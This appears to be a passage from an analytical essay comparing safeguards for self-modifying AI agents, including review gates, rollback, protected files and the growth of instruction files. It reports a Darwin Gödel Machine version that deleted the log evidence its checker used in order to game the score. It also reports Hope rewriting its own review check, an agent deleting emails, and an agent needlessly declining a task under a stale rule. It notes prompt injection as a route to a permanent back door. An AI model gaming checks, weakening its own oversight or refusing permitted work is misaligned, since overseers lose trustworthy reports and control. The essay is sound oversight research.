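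The owner first chooses how much the agent may edit. The strictest mode blocks all changes to the agent's own repository. The next allows ordinary changes but protects the files that govern the agent. The most permissive mode also allows changes to those files if the changes pass review.

When the agent proposes a change, a fixed program runs some basic checks, for example on the version number and the size of the code. The harness then computes a fingerprint of the diff, a short string that changes if the diff does, and several models review the diff against a written constitution, which the harness loads in full for every task. If too few reviewers respond, the change can't pass. After the review, the harness computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if the two don't match, so the agent commits exactly what the reviewers saw. In one of the owner's settings, another model also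 examines the whole repository for effects elsewhere.

After the review, staging health checks are meant to stop a faulty version before it takes over, and crash rollback is meant to restore an earlier version if the new one fails. Razzhigaev and colleagues name both safeguards but don't explain what the health checks test or report how often either safeguard has worked.

The parts that start and stop the agent are outside the repository. A supervisor program reads the owner's stop command, `/panic`, before the agent does, and stops the agent and everything it has started. Summer Yue had no such control when her OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails. The spending limit is also outside the repository. The owner sends commands and chooses the models through a separate channel that requires authentication. An agent that could switch models freely might pick one that refuses fewer requests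 or costs far more, without any visible change in how the agent works.

However, the review program is in the repository, so in the most permissive mode the agent could weaken its own review if the current reviewers approved the change. Hope has already altered one check. Its reviews of its own system kept failing because the material didn't fit into the reviewing model's context, so it rewrote the code that selects the material to favour files closely connected to many others. This was probably an improvement, since the reviews had been failing altogether, but they can now miss a fault in a file that the selection leaves out.

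### What Hope's record shows

By 6 August 2026, after 161 days, Hope's history contained 1,085 self-modification commits. Reviewers had examined 1,522 attempted edits, and their recent block rate was 63.5 percent. That rate doesn't measure how many of the blocked edits were wrong or how many wrong edits passed.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. If reviewers had blocked 63.5 percent throughout, only about 556 edits would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. Either the reviewers were more lenient earlier, or the two counts cover different things, since rollbacks, for example, don't need a review.

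Hope also keeps a register of 40 types of recurring fault, with 659 recurrences in total. It is supposed to remove the cause of each type, but the totals don't show how many recurrences came after the repair.

The paper describes one incident related to recovery. Nearly all the uncommitted files in the agent's working folder disappeared, which triggered a rescue mechanism that was already in place. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found no recorded case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but they don't report how many shutdowns there were.

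The paper's most prominent results are benchmark scores, such as 86.7 percent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. These scores come from fixed versions on a separate line of development, with self-modification switched off, so they are evidence that the harness is capable but not that its changes to itself are safe. The researchers did not run a copy of Hope without the review, so nobody knows how many errors the review prevented. They acknowledge that Hope is a single case and that its reviewers may miss the same errors it does.

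### Building, testing and restarting

yoyo-evolve is a much smaller project, a coding agent that edits its own source in separate sessions. According to yoyo's *Safety & Anti-Crash Guarantees*, it grew from about 200 lines of code to more than 3,100 without a broken build ever reaching the main branch. The agent builds the program and runs the tests after every edit, and it may commit only if both succeed. At the end of a session, a script checks the build again. If it fails, the agent has three attempts to repair it before the script restores the source folder from the start of the session. The agent's journal survives, so the next session can learn from the failure.

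The restore covers only the folder `src/`. yoyo is written in Rust, and Rust projects list the libraries they need in a file outside that folder, so a faulty entry there would remain. The CI checks run after the agent has pushed its work to the main branch, so their results can guide repairs in the next session but don't keep faults out of that branch.

Two rules protect the checks. The agent must never delete a test, and only people may change certain files, including the update script, the CI settings and the agent's constitution. The first rule doesn't stop an agent from changing what a test checks. In the web shop, an agent could keep the free shipping test but change the order value from 60 to 600. The second rule works only if it is enforced. According to yoyo's constitution, the agent's tools include a shell that can run any command, and the safety page doesn't describe anything that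 would stop such a command from changing a protected file. The page does list errors the tests don't cover, slower performance and a worse user experience as problems that could get past the checks.

lispmeister's *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware*, a proposal from March 2026, would let OpenClaw patch its own source code but leave the decisive step to a person. The agent would find a bug, write a patch and commit it to a separate branch. After a person had reviewed and merged the patch, OpenClaw would rebuild itself and restart. In a more cautious variant, a second agent with its own workspace does the programming, and the first only passes on bug reports.

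The reason for this caution is prompt injection. OpenClaw reads messages and emails from strangers, and if it could also rewrite and restart itself, an instruction hidden in a message or email could become a permanent back door. lispmeister therefore wants the merge to stay manual, or at least to require a login that the agent can't trigger while it handles messages. The proposal includes no test. Its sample skill only instructs the agent to use a branch, which doesn't block a merge, so the agent's account on the code server would also have to lack the right to merge.

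Two months later, *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented a working system that rewrites OpenClaw's source code. The system collects conversations in which the agent did badly, has a coding agent diagnose and patch the harness, and runs the new version on the same tasks in isolated containers. If the results are good enough, the user decides whether to install the new version.

A supervisor outside the agent's container replaces the old version with the new one, because a program that has stopped can't start its own replacement. The supervisor checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row succeed, the swap is complete. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to work. It looks that version up in a separate record, so a faulty request can't cause it to restore a bad version.

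The checks show only that the new version is running. The user's conversations, memory and logins carry over from one version to the next, so the user doesn't have to start over. But if the new version damages this data, restoring the old program doesn't recover it.

The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 (out of 1) on the four office tasks whose failures had prompted the patch. Cai and colleagues tested no other tasks, although the patch also blocks certain shell commands and could have broken something else. They also had the test approve the swap automatically, so it provides no evidence about human consent.

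Other designs test even less by default. In *Exo* (2026), an independent guardian program activates any new version that builds, although developers can add stricter checks. Exo can roll back the agent's code, stored state and working environment separately. The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays at most three past failures and two past successes, so it can miss side effects in other situations.

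### Selecting versions by benchmark score

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent and builds an archive of versions. In each round, a fixed program chooses a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new version first attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest versions attempt 200. Every version that compiles and can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved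 50 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first one, using the same underlying model.

The archive is a kind of version history, and Zhang and colleagues tested how much it helped. Without the archive, the system always modified its latest working version and improved less, because one poor change held back those that followed. The system still kept the latest version that could edit code, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when it can't return to any earlier version.

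Two of the best agent's ancestors performed worse than the versions they were built from. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, and the best agent would never have been built. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore takes into account how well all of a version's descendants perform. Accepting a temporary drop in performance suits research in a sandbox, but it is harder to justify in a live assistant, whose users would have to work with a worse version now in the hope of a better one later.

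In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools that it hadn't run. A checker looked for signs of this in the agent's logs. One version got a perfect score of 2 after two changes without solving the problem. It had removed the log entries that the checker relied on, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Another version partly solved the problem and scored 1.67, so selecting by score would have favoured the wrong one. The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agent because they found that agents got around the checker more often when they could see the code.

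The agent could edit the code that produced the checker's evidence, though not the checker itself. This trick would probably have failed if the sandbox, rather than that code, had recorded the tool calls.

### Who may change the instructions

A bad instruction doesn't crash anything, so Costa (2025), in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping*, relies on ratings by users to detect it. His system stores the agent's instructions in Git, tries each proposed edit in live conversations, and keeps it only if

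*average rating afterwards ≥ average rating before + 0.05*

on a scale of one to five stars. The improvement must also be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the edit fails, the agent can revise it once, and after a second failure the system restores the last good version.

An edit with no effect would pass such a test about one time in 20, or one in ten with the second attempt, so an agent that proposed 100 useless edits would add about ten of them to its instructions. A harmful edit also stays in use until enough ratings have arrived. Costa reports large gains in speed at his technical support job, but he was the only operator, and his figures are for the whole system rather than the gate.

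Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, bases an agent's permissions on the kind of text it is changing. He studied his private repository of job search, language learning and paperwork files over six weeks in which three agent tools edited it daily. Under his policy, "records are appended, rules are asked", agents could freely add log entries, vocabulary or job leads, but needed his approval in the conversation to change a rule, a skill or a check. This division makes sense because a wrong rule can do far more damage than a wrong log entry. But he did not test the policy against an alternative, so its effect on errors is unknown.

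He did test whether a model could find outdated or altered text afterwards. He planted 20 errors in a copy of the repository, including one changed rule, and had three models audit the documentation three times each. They found the changed rule in seven of the nine audits. They did less well on 47 real statements that had gone out of date. The best model found about half of them per audit, and all nine audits missed the same 12. Since every planted error contradicted another document or the project's history, an altered rule that contradicts nothing would probably be harder to find.

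Even with approval, the rules and skills together grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in 41 days, although Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cut them by a third halfway through. Each addition may have seemed reasonable by itself, since it usually followed a mistake.

### Rules that outlive their purpose

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then checked whether some of these fixes were still necessary. He restored the repository to its state just before each of five fixes, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task, and repeated the test with only that fix added. The table shows how often the failure occurred.

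| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated count of skills | Check before commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision since reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Forbidden dash in a letter | Check before commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Git reset that destroys notes | Guard on commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Exaggerated time estimate | Written rule | Task declined | Task declined |

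Only the second row tests whether a written rule is still needed. In the third row, a written ban on the dash was in force throughout, and in the fourth, the agent never tried the dangerous command. Three runs are also very few, since a failure that still happened in a third of runs would have about a 30 percent chance of not appearing in any of the three.

In the last row, the agent declined the task because another rule told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The restored repository contained old deadlines, but the agent read the current date from the computer, so it thought they were imminent. Code-based safeguards caused problems too. The command guard blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and its pattern missed a variant of the destructive reset.

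Rules that are no longer needed therefore still have a downside, and a version history makes it cheap to check for. Together, the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in computing. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and when to retest the rule.

Rules accumulate in other projects as well. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the average file more than tripled in length over its life. People rarely removed individual instructions and were less likely to remove older ones. About two thirds of disappearances happened when someone rewrote most of a file at once, after which the file began to grow again.

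Chakrabarti attributes this to forgotten reasons. Someone who no longer knows why a rule exists can't tell whether it is safe to remove, and testing every combination of rules is impossible for a long file. If the chance of deletion falls fast enough with age, some instructions will never go:

*long-run growth per commit = instructions added per commit × share never deleted*

He estimates the share at 74.5 percent, not counting wholesale rewrites. The data can't prove that forgetting is the cause, but they fit that explanation better than the alternatives he tested.

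He also ran an experiment in which models maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds. Without notes on why each instruction existed, the set ended up 211 percent larger than a reference set. With notes, it was only 1.4 percent larger and worked equally well. The tasks were artificial, and the agents met only 44 percent of the hidden requirements either way. Still, writing down the reason for a rule takes only a moment, and people can do it in the file or the commit message.

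Researchers don't yet know whether edits to instructions lead to better code. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to classify such edits and compare the code that agents write between one edit and the next. They have published the design but no results. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because people often change instructions just after something has gone wrong.

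### Keeping the safeguards out of reach

If an agent can edit its quality gate, one wrongly approved change to the gate can let through all later changes. If it can edit its tests, a faulty version can look correct. The same is true if it can edit the logs and measurements that a check relies on, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. If it can rewrite its version history, there may be no good version left to restore. The program that restores the old version also has to keep running when the agent can't.

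An instruction not to touch these parts works only as long as the agent obeys it, and a bad edit can make the agent stop obeying. Keeping them under a separate user account or on a second machine, as with the retrofitted assistant, is therefore safer. The systems differ in how much they protect these parts, and the full benefit has not been measured in any of them.

| System | Kept from the agent | Comparison without the safeguards |
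|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | Supervisor, stop command, spending limit | None |
| yoyo-evolve | Update script, CI settings, constitution | None |
| MOSS | Supervisor, which makes the swap | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Selection program | For the archive only |
| Private repository | Rules and checks, by written policy | For five fixes, not for the policy |

Because of this separation, the agent can't repair a faulty safeguard, even when it has correctly identified the fault. If yoyo's update script breaks, a person has to fix it. Protected checks also become incomplete as the agent gains new abilities. If it learns to make phone calls, the old tests won't cover those calls, and somebody has to approve new tests.

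Hope attempted between nine and ten reviewed edits a day, so a person who spent ten minutes reviewing each would need over an hour and a half every day, and might soon approve them as routinely as users approve permission prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed selection process may also slow the agent's improvement, and suggest letting future versions change it.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent add tests freely but require a person's approval to change or remove one. A badly written new test can block good changes, but it can't let through a bad change that the existing tests would have caught. Because the collection will keep growing, each test needs a note of the failure that prompted it, so that people can later judge whether it is safe to delete.
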